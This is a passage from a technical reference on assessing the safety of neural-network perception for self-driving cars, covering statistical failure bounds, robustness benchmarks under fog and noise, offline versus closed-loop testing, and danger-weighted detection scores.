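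A stricter form of conformal prediction gives a guarantee for the particular set of recordings, with a stated confidence. To support 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence when C is the worst score, the developer needs 2,995 approaches. An ordinary test that counts failures and finds none needs the same number, so conformal prediction allows flexibility in what the score measures but doesn't reduce the evidence needed to show that failures are rare. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) reports limitations in how recent work on the safety of control systems has interpreted such guarantees.

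*Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Scheerer, Take and Klamroth, 2024) addresses failure probability through reliability, since a lower bound on reliability is an upper bound on failure probability.

Researchers also combine these guarantees with analysis of the network. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) does this for networks that label every pixel of an image, including images of streets. It estimates from samples which outputs are reachable when the input changes, and uses conformal prediction to attach a probability to the estimate. Conformal bounds tend to become very cautious with so many outputs, and the method is designed to tighten them. As with other robustness results, the probability refers to changes to a given image, so the distribution of images on the road would have to come from another source.

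### An uncertain operational profile

TU Wien Informatics' *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2025) announced a method for calculating exactly how reliably a network operates within a defined input domain. To apply the result to road use, a developer would still need the operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in use.

A language model's overall accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of tasks it is given. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. If nine tasks in ten resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, its overall accuracy is 87.3 per cent. If the proportions are reversed, it is 58.8 per cent. The evaluation used illustrative task mixes rather than measured ones.

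One response is to report a range of failure probabilities that reflects the uncertainty about the profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for groups of language-model agents. It divides the possible tasks into subdomains, as the Liverpool model divides inputs into cells, but allows a range of values for the share of tasks in each subdomain. The range narrows as the record of actual use grows. In the example of the detector in fog, a developer who knows only that fog occurs between 1 and 10 per cent of the time would report an error rate between 0.12 and 0.29 per cent, and would have to use the higher figure for safety.

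*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lets an assessor state only the prior beliefs about the network that the evidence supports. It then reports the least favourable result across all probability distributions consistent with those beliefs and the operational data. A proof that covers a share m of the profile could support one such belief, that the failure probability is at most 1 − m. The basic model assumes that classifications are independent draws from a stable profile, an assumption that successive frames from a moving car violate.

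## Benchmark experiments on small perturbations and natural changes

Proofs of robustness usually cover small pixel changes, but developers also want to know whether a network that resists such changes will make fewer errors in fog, in the dark or on unfamiliar streets. Researchers have tested this by running the same networks on altered images and on new photographs. Resistance to small changes predicts errors under random noise almost exactly, but it predicts errors under changes in weather much less well.

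### Noise and the distance to the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared how often a network errs on noisy copies of an image with the distance from the original to the nearest image the network gets wrong. They used Gaussian noise, which changes each number in the image independently by a random amount with standard deviation σ. They measured distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

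Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall at distance d from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can cause an error, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. If the network errs on a share μ of noisy copies, then

d = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the normal quantile, the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1 per cent it is 2.33. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away.

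A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, from the original. The network classifies 99 of 100 such copies correctly, yet it misclassifies an image more than 20 times closer to the original. Random noise hardly ever points toward that image, but an attacker can find it.

Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the flat-wall formula was approximately correct for most test images from CIFAR10 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For one ImageNet photograph, the network misclassified 0.1 per cent of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189.

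If the formula held exactly, it would convert a robustness distance into a failure probability. Moving the boundary from 2.33 to 4.75 standard deviations away from the image would cut the error rate in noise from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. But if the boundary isn't flat, its distance from the original image does not guarantee a low error rate, because errors could fill most of the space just beyond that distance, where the noisy copies lie. Ford and colleagues describe a network for handwritten digits that became more robust to small changes but no more accurate in noise.

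A related bound holds for a boundary of any shape, but it starts from the noisy copies. If half of them are at least m away from the nearest error, then

error rate in noise ≤ 1 − Φ(m ÷ σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. To use this as a safety bound, a developer would have to prove the distance m. A search is not enough, because there may be a closer error that it did not find.

Even a proven bound might not help much on the road. Camera noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step is about 0.004 on this scale, so a flat decision boundary at a distance of 0.23 is 59 standard deviations away. In good light, sensor noise would practically never push the image across that boundary, so any errors the network makes in use probably have other causes.

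### When the change has a direction

Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the image's distance from the decision boundary, where the network's classification changes, determines the error rate. Fog shifts many pixels together towards the same grey, so its effect depends on whether it moves the image towards that boundary.

Suppose networks A and B both classify an image correctly, and the image lies 0.23 units from A's decision boundary and 0.46 units from B's. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, A misclassifies 1 per cent of noisy copies and B about 2 in a million. Fog that moves the image by 5 units can still leave A right and make B wrong, even though B's boundary is twice as far away. This happens if the movement is parallel to A's boundary but carries the image 1 unit towards B's, which is far enough to cross it.

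Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a benchmark in 2019 that tests networks on such changes. It applies 15 synthetic *corruptions*, including noise, blur, fog, snow and lower contrast, to standard test images at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues used it to test how training on noisy images affects an ImageNet network. The training raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3 to 67.5 per cent but lowered it in synthetic fog from 60.0 to 54.0 per cent. Average accuracy over the corruptions they could run still rose, from 45.0 to 52.6 per cent. That average weights each corruption equally, so a developer whose vehicle often drives in fog could choose the worse network by relying on it.

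Details of the test can also matter more than the corruption itself. The same network was right on 57 per cent of images with the most severe noise, but on only 10 per cent of those images when they were saved as compressed files, although people can hardly see the difference.

### New photographs in place of altered ones

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over to unaltered photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The natural tests included video frames and ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

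More accurate networks tend to do better on every test, so a high score on new photographs doesn't by itself show robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of one network whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent on the new images and another whose accuracy falls from 90 to 76 per cent. The second is slightly better on the new images but loses far more. To separate the two effects, they fitted a curve β to networks with no special robustness training. It predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on ordinary ones. They then defined

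effective robustness = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

A network has zero effective robustness if its accuracy on the new images is what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They also calculated *relative robustness*, which is the change in accuracy on the new images when a developer adds robustness training to a given network. Training can raise effective robustness and still make the network less accurate on both sets of images, so a useful method has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

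Performance on synthetic tests was a poor predictor of robustness to natural changes. The correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Training on far more data helped more consistently, but the best of these networks only reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

One exception was an adversarially trained network tested on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. It had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Its training had therefore made it more accurate on images that differ from ordinary photographs by much more than small pixel changes.

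Results on video were mixed. Taori and colleagues scored each network on its worst answer among neighbouring frames that look alike to people, which is fairly close to measuring local robustness. On one video collection, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above what their ordinary accuracy predicted. But among networks of one common design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average. If both averages applied to the same network, its poorer performance on ordinary frames would have lowered its predicted accuracy by about 15 points, and the gain in robustness would have recovered less than half of that.

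*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) offers a possible reason why resistance to attacks carries over so poorly to natural changes. The study used an artificial image task that let the researchers control which images could occur, and it found adversarial errors almost everywhere. When they allowed only changes that produced another possible image, 90 per cent of those errors disappeared. The rest were mostly hard cases near the true border between classes, where ordinary test errors also occur. If road images behave similarly, much of adversarial training corrects errors on images that a camera will never record.

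### Driving networks since 2025

The 2020 results concern classifiers of everyday photographs. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports much the same result on attacks for object detectors. Across 61 detectors, it found no correlation between resistance to attacks and performance under synthetic corruptions, but a strong one between ordinary performance and performance under corruptions. The evidence on attacks is weak, however, because the benchmark uses each detector's worst score over all corruptions, and nearly all detectors failed under a few of them, such as one type of fog and some motion blur. With so many scores near the bottom of the scale, the analysis could easily miss a real relationship.

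More favourable evidence comes from networks that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of a street scene. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, trained such networks on Cityscapes street images and compared their scores under the 15 synthetic corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a collection of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The last column below is the squared correlation, the share of the variation between networks that a linear relationship explains.

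| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, although not for every condition. Synthetic snow is a good proxy even though it doesn't look much like real snow. Synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably indicate which real condition it represents.

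This does not contradict the older result, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores without removing the effect of ordinary accuracy. If accuracy in good conditions had a correlation of 0.87 with both the synthetic and the real scores, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.76 between the two scores. This may not matter to a developer who is only choosing between networks, but it gives one who trains a network to raise its synthetic score less reason to expect the same gain in real weather.

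Synthetic tests can also help find images that a network is likely to misclassify. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had rephotographed from screens and prints. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it classified correctly and ranked them by its average confidence in the correct class under synthetic corruptions. In mild conditions, the 20 per cent of images with the lowest confidence contained 67 per cent of the failures on screens and 45 per cent of those on prints. Ranking by confidence on the unaltered images found 58 and 36 per cent, and a random choice would find 20 per cent. The synthetic tests therefore helped predict failures under physical changes, which could help a developer with a limited budget for physical tests. The method doesn't give a failure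 rate, because it deliberately picks difficult images.

A network's robustness to one synthetic change is a fairly poor guide to its robustness to another. *CrowdCC* (2026) compared the rankings of crowd-counting networks under different corruptions. Of 253 pairs of corruptions, only 8 had a rank correlation of 0.8 or more. The benchmark also adjusts its synthetic rain and snow to match real images on two measures of appearance for each, but it does not show that the rankings hold in real weather.

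Accuracy also depends on how severe the change is. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that recent detectors steadily lose accuracy as synthetic corruptions get stronger. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's advantage over another can disappear under a change only slightly stronger than the one tested. Extrapolating from tests at one level is therefore unsafe, and a requirement for fog needs tests throughout the range of visibility it covers.

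### Pedestrians in real fog, rain and darkness

Real weather is a more direct test. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, an apparently unreviewed manuscript, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear days and tested them on 3,134 images from ACDC. The table shows mean average precision over cars, buses, trucks and people, with a required overlap of 0.5, for two of the detectors. YOLO11m finds objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN, an older design, first proposes regions and then classifies them.

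| Condition | YOLO11m, score | YOLO11m, people found | Faster R-CNN, score | Faster R-CNN, people found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear day | 0.68 | 55% | 0.56 | 59% |
| Fog | 0.69 | 45% | 0.60 | 53% |
| Rain | 0.52 | 42% | 0.45 | 48% |
| Snow | 0.52 | 47% | 0.47 | 56% |
| Night | 0.32 | 36% | 0.28 | 39% |

YOLO11m found 55 per cent of people on clear days but only 45 per cent in fog. Its combined score did not reflect this drop because the model did better on trucks and buses in fog, though the fog images contained only 23 buses.

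Mahin and colleagues rank detectors by the share of their clear-day score they keep in bad conditions. Faster R-CNN comes first with 80 per cent, against 75 per cent for YOLO11m, although YOLO11m has the higher average score in bad conditions. Faster R-CNN also finds more people, but at night only 31 per cent of the people it reports are real, against 74 per cent for YOLO11m. Which detector is safer depends on how the vehicle handles false alarms, which this ranking doesn't take into account.

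These figures count every labelled person in single images, however distant, so they aren't miss rates for encounters on the road. The effect of weather is also uncertain because the training and test images come from different collections, and cameras and streets changed along with the weather. Mahin and colleagues still attribute the losses to conditions alone. A test on clear-day images from the second collection would have separated these effects. They also didn't measure resistance to small pixel changes, so the experiment can't show whether a more robust detector would have lost less.

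The YOLO detectors' confidence values stayed close to their actual precision in all conditions, with an average gap below 0.03. This helps in judging the boxes a detector reports, but a pedestrian it never reports has no confidence value. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates whether a different confidence threshold for each kind of weather could recover missed objects, and how many false alarms this would add. It also points out that the real test sets are small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images. Even if a detector made no errors on them, this would show only that its failure rate is below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

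Tests of sensor faults often depend on simulation. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) evaluates detectors for driving by blanking out camera views, removing lidar beams or narrowing the lidar's field of view. Such tests measure performance after a fault occurs, but not how often faults occur or how long they last.

### How a more robust network can exceed the budget

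Adversarial training often lowers ordinary accuracy, as it did for the small ground vehicle that Dong and colleagues tested. The added errors count against a failure budget, which limits errors from every cause. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR10 images with the most severe loss of contrast. The ordinary network classified 85.7 per cent correctly and the adversarially trained one 55.3 per cent, although the adversarially trained network was better at resisting small changes.

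Pai's sign detector can be used to illustrate how such a loss might affect a failure budget. The detector examines 12 images of each sign, must detect the sign in at least 6 of them, and is allowed to miss at most 1 sign in 5,000. The example assumes that 5 per cent of approaches are in fog, where the network's miss rate per image is 0.14 before adversarial training and 0.45 after it. These are roughly the error rates in the contrast test, but the miss rates in clear air are invented. The example also assumes that, in given weather, misses in different images are independent.

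| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate per image, clear air | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Miss rate per image, fog | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Average miss rate per image | 0.083 | 0.118 |
| Share of signs missed | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻² |
| Compared with the budget | a sixth | 65 times |

The per-input error rate rises by about 40 per cent, but the share of missed signs rises 400-fold, because in fog the network now often misses more than half of the 12 images. The average of 0.118 is still below 0.124, the limit for staying within the budget under Pai's formula. A developer who checked only robust accuracy and this average might well approve the second network.

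The outcome depends on the invented frequencies. If attackers altered many signs, or if the camera produced strong noise, the adversarially trained network could be safer. But *AdROD* (2026) found that adversarial training protected driving detectors less well when the attack used a different pattern or target object from those in training.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a standard benchmark for resistance to attacks and analysed performance under other changes separately. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* likewise sets separate safety goals for failures in unfamiliar driving conditions and failures caused by crafted images. This separation makes sense because reducing one kind of failure can increase the other.

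A developer who needs fewer misses in fog can also train for fog directly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes training with a model of a natural change, such as haze or shadow, instead of arbitrary pixel changes. On street signs, the method's advantage over ordinary training grew as conditions became harder, though it was only modest in rain. The method requires a realistic model of each condition, and the weak correlation between synthetic and real fog suggests that this may be hard to build.

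## Simulation experiments linking perception errors to collisions

The benchmark experiments ran networks on stored images, so a mistake on one image could not affect the next. On the road, a slight steering error soon changes the car's position, and therefore the images its camera records. A *closed-loop test* includes this effect because the network's outputs control a vehicle, usually a simulated one. Such a test can count collisions directly, and its results often differ from those on stored images.

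Perception errors can matter less or more on the road than tests on stored images suggest. Tracking software keeps track of a sign that the detector loses for a few frames, and a car that detects a pedestrian late can still stop if it has enough road left. Other errors add up. For example, two steering networks could each have a heading error of 1 degree in every frame, and so the same average error on stored images. If the first network's errors alternate between left and right, a car it steers at 20 metres per second stays close to the middle of the lane. If the second always errs to the left, its car drifts by 35 cm a second at the same speed and, if nothing corrects it, is 1.5 metres off course after just over four seconds.

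### Steering on recordings and steering in a simulator

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how closely a network's results on recorded driving agree with its results when it drives. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, a simulator for city driving, using between 12 minutes and 80 hours of recorded driving. An automated expert with full knowledge of the simulated town controlled the speed. They tested each network on recordings of the expert's driving and then had it drive 25 trips.

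Codevilla and colleagues found that, in a town and weather not used in training, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, so a linear relationship explained about 15 per cent of the variation. They calculated this for the better half of the networks, which are the ones a developer would choose between, but narrowing the range in this way usually lowers a correlation. Two of the networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, yet one completed 56 per cent of its trips and the other 4 per cent.

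Other ways of testing on stored images predicted driving better.

| Test on stored images | Size of correlation with trips completed |
| --- | --- |
| Squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, recordings with disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
| Absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice between left, straight and right | 0.65 |
| Squared error, forward and side cameras | 0.77 |

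An ordinary recording of good driving contains few views from a car that has gone off course, although a network that makes mistakes will often encounter them. The side cameras provide similar images because they point 30 degrees to the left and right, and the recordings with disturbances include the expert's recoveries. Adding up errors over successive frames should show steady drift, but it did not improve on plain absolute error.

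In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) compared pass/fail results instead of correlations. They took two publicly available steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, and generated 50 random scenarios with different roads and weather in a commercial simulator. A network passed the stored-image test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the driving test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

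| Verdict | Autumn | Chauffeur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Passed on images, failed when driving | 22 | 17 |
| Failed on images, passed when driving | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |

Autumn passed 26 scenarios when tested on stored images but failed 22 of them when it controlled the car. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1 degree on every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) also argues that nobody can trace in advance how such errors lead to a failure.

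The zeros in the third row suggest that a large error on stored images reliably predicts failure in the driving tests. But both networks failed most of those tests, so the zeros could also arise by chance. Autumn passed only four driving tests, and all four would fall among its 26 passes on images by chance about once in 15 times. The evidence from Chauffeur is much stronger, since the same coincidence with nine scenarios would happen about once in 800 times. Ul Haq and colleagues reached the same conclusions in a longer study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021).

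### What a replication changed

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella objected to how Ul Haq and colleagues calculated the error on stored images. In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), they repeated the 2019 comparison and found high agreement between the two kinds of test.

One objection was that the error was averaged over the whole scenario. If a network is wrong by 20 degrees for 1.5 seconds of a one-minute drive and by half a degree for the rest, its average error is about 1 degree, well under the 2.5-degree limit. Another objection was that the correct steering angles came from an autopilot that had followed its own path. When a car is about to leave the road, the network receives different images from those the autopilot received, so the autopilot's angles are weak evidence of what the network should have done.

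Stocco and colleagues therefore looked only at the images just before a failure. For each one, they found the most similar image in the training data and used its steering angle as the correct answer. They did this in a simulator and with a small radio-controlled car. Large errors on images now usually matched failures of the car, with few false alarms and few missed failures. In most sequences that ended in failure, they could see the errors accumulate.

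The replication shows that the errors can be found in stored images if developers examine the right ones. Developers still need the closed-loop test to find out where the car fails and to record the images leading up to each failure. A requirement on stored images should therefore limit the error over short stretches of driving and include images taken off the ideal path.

Both studies also examined whether simulated images can stand in for real ones. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with real recordings that called for similar steering. Autumn's average error differed by less than 2.5 degrees in 97 per cent of the pairs, but Chauffeur's did so in only 69 per cent. The limit for passing was also 2.5 degrees, so a difference they counted as small could still change whether a network passed. Stocco and colleagues used another network to make simulated images look more like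 real ones, after which the errors on simulated and real images became statistically indistinguishable in many cases.

### Stop signs that the detector misses and the car obeys

Steering errors tend to accumulate, but a car can recover from many detection errors. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether manipulated stop signs that fool a detector also make the car fail to stop. Earlier research had measured only the share of frames in which the detector missed such signs.

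They filmed manipulated signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance ranges. In a simulator, they randomly deleted detections of the stop sign to match the measured rates. The simulated car had its own tracking, planning and braking software. It drove towards the sign ten times at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

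Across five combinations of attack and detector, the detectors missed the manipulated signs in 5 to 71 per cent of frames on average. The car didn't cross the stop line in any run. At 30 miles per hour it needs about 15 metres to brake, and one detector still found the sign in 90 per cent of frames at distances of 15 to 20 metres. The tracking software had therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake.

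The 71 per cent also exaggerates the effect of the attack. It is a plain average over the nine distance ranges, and this detector found no stop signs beyond 20 metres, even unaltered ones. By the same calculation, it missed the unaltered sign in 66 per cent of frames. Most of the attack's apparent success therefore came from the detector's short range. A requirement that averages over all distances has the same weakness, so it would be better to require a detection rate over the stretch of road just before the car must begin to brake.

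The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it seems, because a violation rate of up to about 10 per cent could still produce none in 30 runs for each attack. Deleting detections at random also makes tracking easier, because the errors in successive frames are independent, whereas a real detector's misses tend to occur in consecutive frames.

Developers also cannot rely on the rest of the car to compensate for every attack. Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that accounted for the car's braking and tracking. They report that it raised the violation rate by around 70 per cent, which must mean percentage points, since the earlier attacks had caused no violations.

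### From overlooked hazards to accidents

A simulator can show whether a particular mistake leads to a collision, but accidents are so rare that estimating their probability would take more detailed simulation of ordinary driving than anyone can run. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability of an accident from a much simpler description of driving. BMW uses a stochastic simulation for a similar purpose.

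Popov and colleagues model a car that is always in one of eight states, defined by whether it is on an open road or at an intersection, whether it drives faster or slower than 15 m/s, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. The car stays in each state for a random time and then moves to another. The researchers estimated the rates of these moves from recordings of human drivers, counting every deceleration of at least 2 m/s² as a response to a hazard.

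When a hazard appears, the perception system overlooks it with a fixed probability p. If it does, it detects the hazard late, and the car may or may not avoid an accident. Accidents at high speed count as serious and others as minor. With p = 10⁻³, the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours of driving, slightly more than a year nonstop, was about 10⁻³, and that of a minor accident was 1.2 × 10⁻³. With p = 10⁻⁴, both probabilities were about a tenth as high.

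This is the kind of relationship that a failure budget needs. To see where it comes from, let T be the number of hours the car spends braking for hazards, r the accident rate during a hazard it detects late, and s the accident rate during a hazard it detects in time. As long as accidents are rare,

probability of an accident ≈ T × (p × r + (1 − p) × s)

In this experiment Popov and colleagues set s to zero, so only T × p × r remains. They kept T and r the same for both values of p, so a tenfold reduction in p reduces accidents tenfold. With a real network, r may change too. Retraining often removes the easy misses first, and if the remaining misses occur mainly in fog, where late detection is more dangerous, r rises as p falls. A tenfold reduction in misses would then prevent less than 90% of accidents.

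When Popov and colleagues also let the driving software make mistakes after timely detection, with s = 10⁻⁶, changing p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ made hardly any difference to the probability of an accident. They conclude that the reliability of the driving software, including any safety monitor, has the most influence on that probability.

That conclusion depends on the values they chose for r, which they varied because they had no data for it. The highest was 10⁻³, apparently per hour. A hazard lasts a few seconds, and at this rate a late detection that leaves four seconds of danger ends in an accident about once in 900,000 times. Many of the model's hazards are ordinary braking behind another car, so most late detections should be harmless. But if 1 in 10,000 late detections ended in an accident, a perception system with p = 10⁻⁴ would cause about nine times as many accidents as driving software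 with s = 10⁻⁶. An engineer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of r to set a limit for p.

The model can still show how to divide a budget. If the permitted probability of an accident is B, and p is small, then

p ≤ (B ÷ T − s) ÷ r

If s alone uses up B ÷ T, no perception system is good enough, and the developer has to improve the driving software first.

The accident probabilities are less reliable than the ratio between them. In the recordings, cars that were driving fast through an intersection without braking changed to a different state 3,111 times, but only 2 of those changes were to hard braking while still moving fast at the intersection. In the model, this change has a higher rate than any of the six alternatives, and it happens about a quarter of the time if the probability of each change is proportional to its rate. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored differences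 in how often the changes occurred. Their results for driving software also imply that the car brakes for hazards about a third of the time, which is far too much for normal traffic. These problems affect T and the comparison between open roads and intersections, on which they base advice about where to improve perception first, but not the proportionality between p and the probability of an accident.

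### Scores that weigh errors by danger

Closed-loop tests take a lot of resources, so some researchers try to make tests on stored images more relevant to safety by giving more dangerous errors more weight. For example, missing a cyclist in front should count for more than missing a car that is 50 metres behind and driving away.

In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues describe a safety score that they first presented at a conference in 2020. They predict the paths of the car and all other road users for slightly longer than the car needs to stop. A missed object counts as critical if it would come closer to the car than a safe distance, which depends on speed and direction. They then estimate the collision speed and multiply the detection score by 0.9 if the collision would do almost no harm, 0.75 if it would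 risk minor injuries, 0.5 if it would risk serious ones and 0 if death is highly probable. In one street scene, for which they raised the speeds, a detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections. Its precision was 100 per cent and its recall 56 per cent, but its safety score was 0 because it had missed a cyclist in the car's path. Recall reflects how many objects the detector missed, but not how dangerous each miss was.

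The score in Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), *EPSM*, covers both objects and lane markings. For objects, it combines two numbers between 0 and 1. *Criticality* c describes how urgent it is to detect the object. For two cars on a collision course, it falls from almost 1 when the collision is a second away to almost 0 at four seconds. Severity describes how bad a collision would be and comes from statistical models of injuries in real accidents. The weight w of a missed object is its criticality multiplied by its severity, and the score is

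S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The object with the largest weight comes first, so that one dangerous miss outweighs many correct detections. (Gamerdinger and colleagues say they sort the weights in increasing order, but this would defeat the purpose.) Detected objects must have a weight of 0, or a perfect detector could not score 1.

In a scene with two cars, one might be about to cross the vehicle's path, with a criticality of 0.9, and the other might be harmless, with a criticality of 0.1. Let the severity be 0.8 for both. If the detector misses only the crossing car, w₀ is 0.72 and

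S = 1 − (16 × 0.72) ÷ (16 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.22

If it misses only the harmless car, the score is 0.75. Recall is 50 per cent in both cases.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the safety score on 159 recorded scenarios that end in a collision. In most scenarios, it agreed with ordinary measures such as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In one exception, the car approaches an intersection and the detector never finds a vehicle coming from the left. As the two get closer, the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other objects. The detector was a statistical model of a sensor, with errors that the researchers could control, so the experiment shows how the safety score behaves but not how safe any real network is.

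Neither paper calibrates its score to accident rates. Calibration would require scoring many perception systems, letting them drive, and checking that systems with similar scores have similar accident rates. Both papers do describe what ranges of the score mean, and these descriptions show how loosely the score is connected to accident rates. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good" and associate it with a low probability of minor injuries. Gamerdinger and colleagues associate the same range with the same probability of injury but call it "bad".

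The formula would also need to change before anyone could calibrate it. If the missed object is the only one in the scene, its criticality appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Missing a lone car then gives the same score whether a collision is one second or four seconds away, as long as the severity is the same. The score also has no term for how often such scenes occur.

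A weighted count could be turned into a rate if its weights were probabilities. For each missed object, an engineer would multiply the probability that the miss leads to a collision by the probability that the collision is fatal. Adding up the results over a representative sample of driving and dividing by the hours driven would give an estimate of deaths per hour. The injury models that Gamerdinger and colleagues use already give at least a rough estimate of the probability that a collision is fatal, before they convert it into a severity score. Closed-loop tests could estimate the probability of a collision by deleting the object from the car's perception and counting how often a collision follows.

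### Networks with no detector to receive a budget

All these calculations need a detector whose misses an engineer can count. An *end-to-end* driving network turns camera images directly into driving commands, so it may react to a pedestrian without ever outputting a detection. Codevilla and colleagues and Ul Haq and colleagues both tested networks of this kind for steering. Codevilla and colleagues point out that the usual approach of testing each part on its own benchmark does not apply to these models.

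The accident target still applies, because regulators set it for the whole vehicle. An end-to-end network's share is nearly all of the accident rate allowed for the driving function.

Engineers can still divide the target by type of incident, as Warg and colleagues propose. The driverless shuttle from the start of this reference is allowed to hit a pedestrian at 10 km/h or more at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. It must brake for a pedestrian 0.02 times per hour, so at most 1 in 100,000 of these encounters can end in such a collision. When the shuttle had a separate detector, the detector could miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, because something else prevented the collision in 99 of 100 misses. With an end-to-end network, the developer has to demonstrate the collision rate of 1 in 100,000 directly.

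That takes about 300,000 independent encounters without a collision for 95 per cent confidence, or 15 million hours on the road at one encounter every 50 hours. A simulator can produce encounters on demand, but the images, the pedestrians' behaviour and the mix of situations would all have to be realistic enough for such a small failure rate to be meaningful. Chauffeur's results differed between simulated and real images, which shows that whether simulated images are realistic enough can depend on the network.

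A separate emergency brake, with its own sensor and detector, would let engineers divide the budget again. If the brake prevented 99 of every 100 collisions that the driving network would otherwise cause, the network could fail in 1 encounter in 1,000, and about 3,000 encounters would be enough to test it. The developer would have to measure the brake's success in situations where the network fails, because the same conditions, such as fog, may cause both to fail. To show a success rate of 99 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would have to test the brake in about 300 such situations and find that it prevented every collision.

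Developers can still use stored images to find weaknesses in an end-to-end network if they look at the results for each manoeuvre. Codevilla and colleagues compared three networks on real dashboard videos, where each had to choose whether to accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. The best network was right 83 per cent of the time overall but only 51 per cent in turns. All three scored about 90 per cent on straight stretches, so a test set with few turns would hardly distinguish between them.

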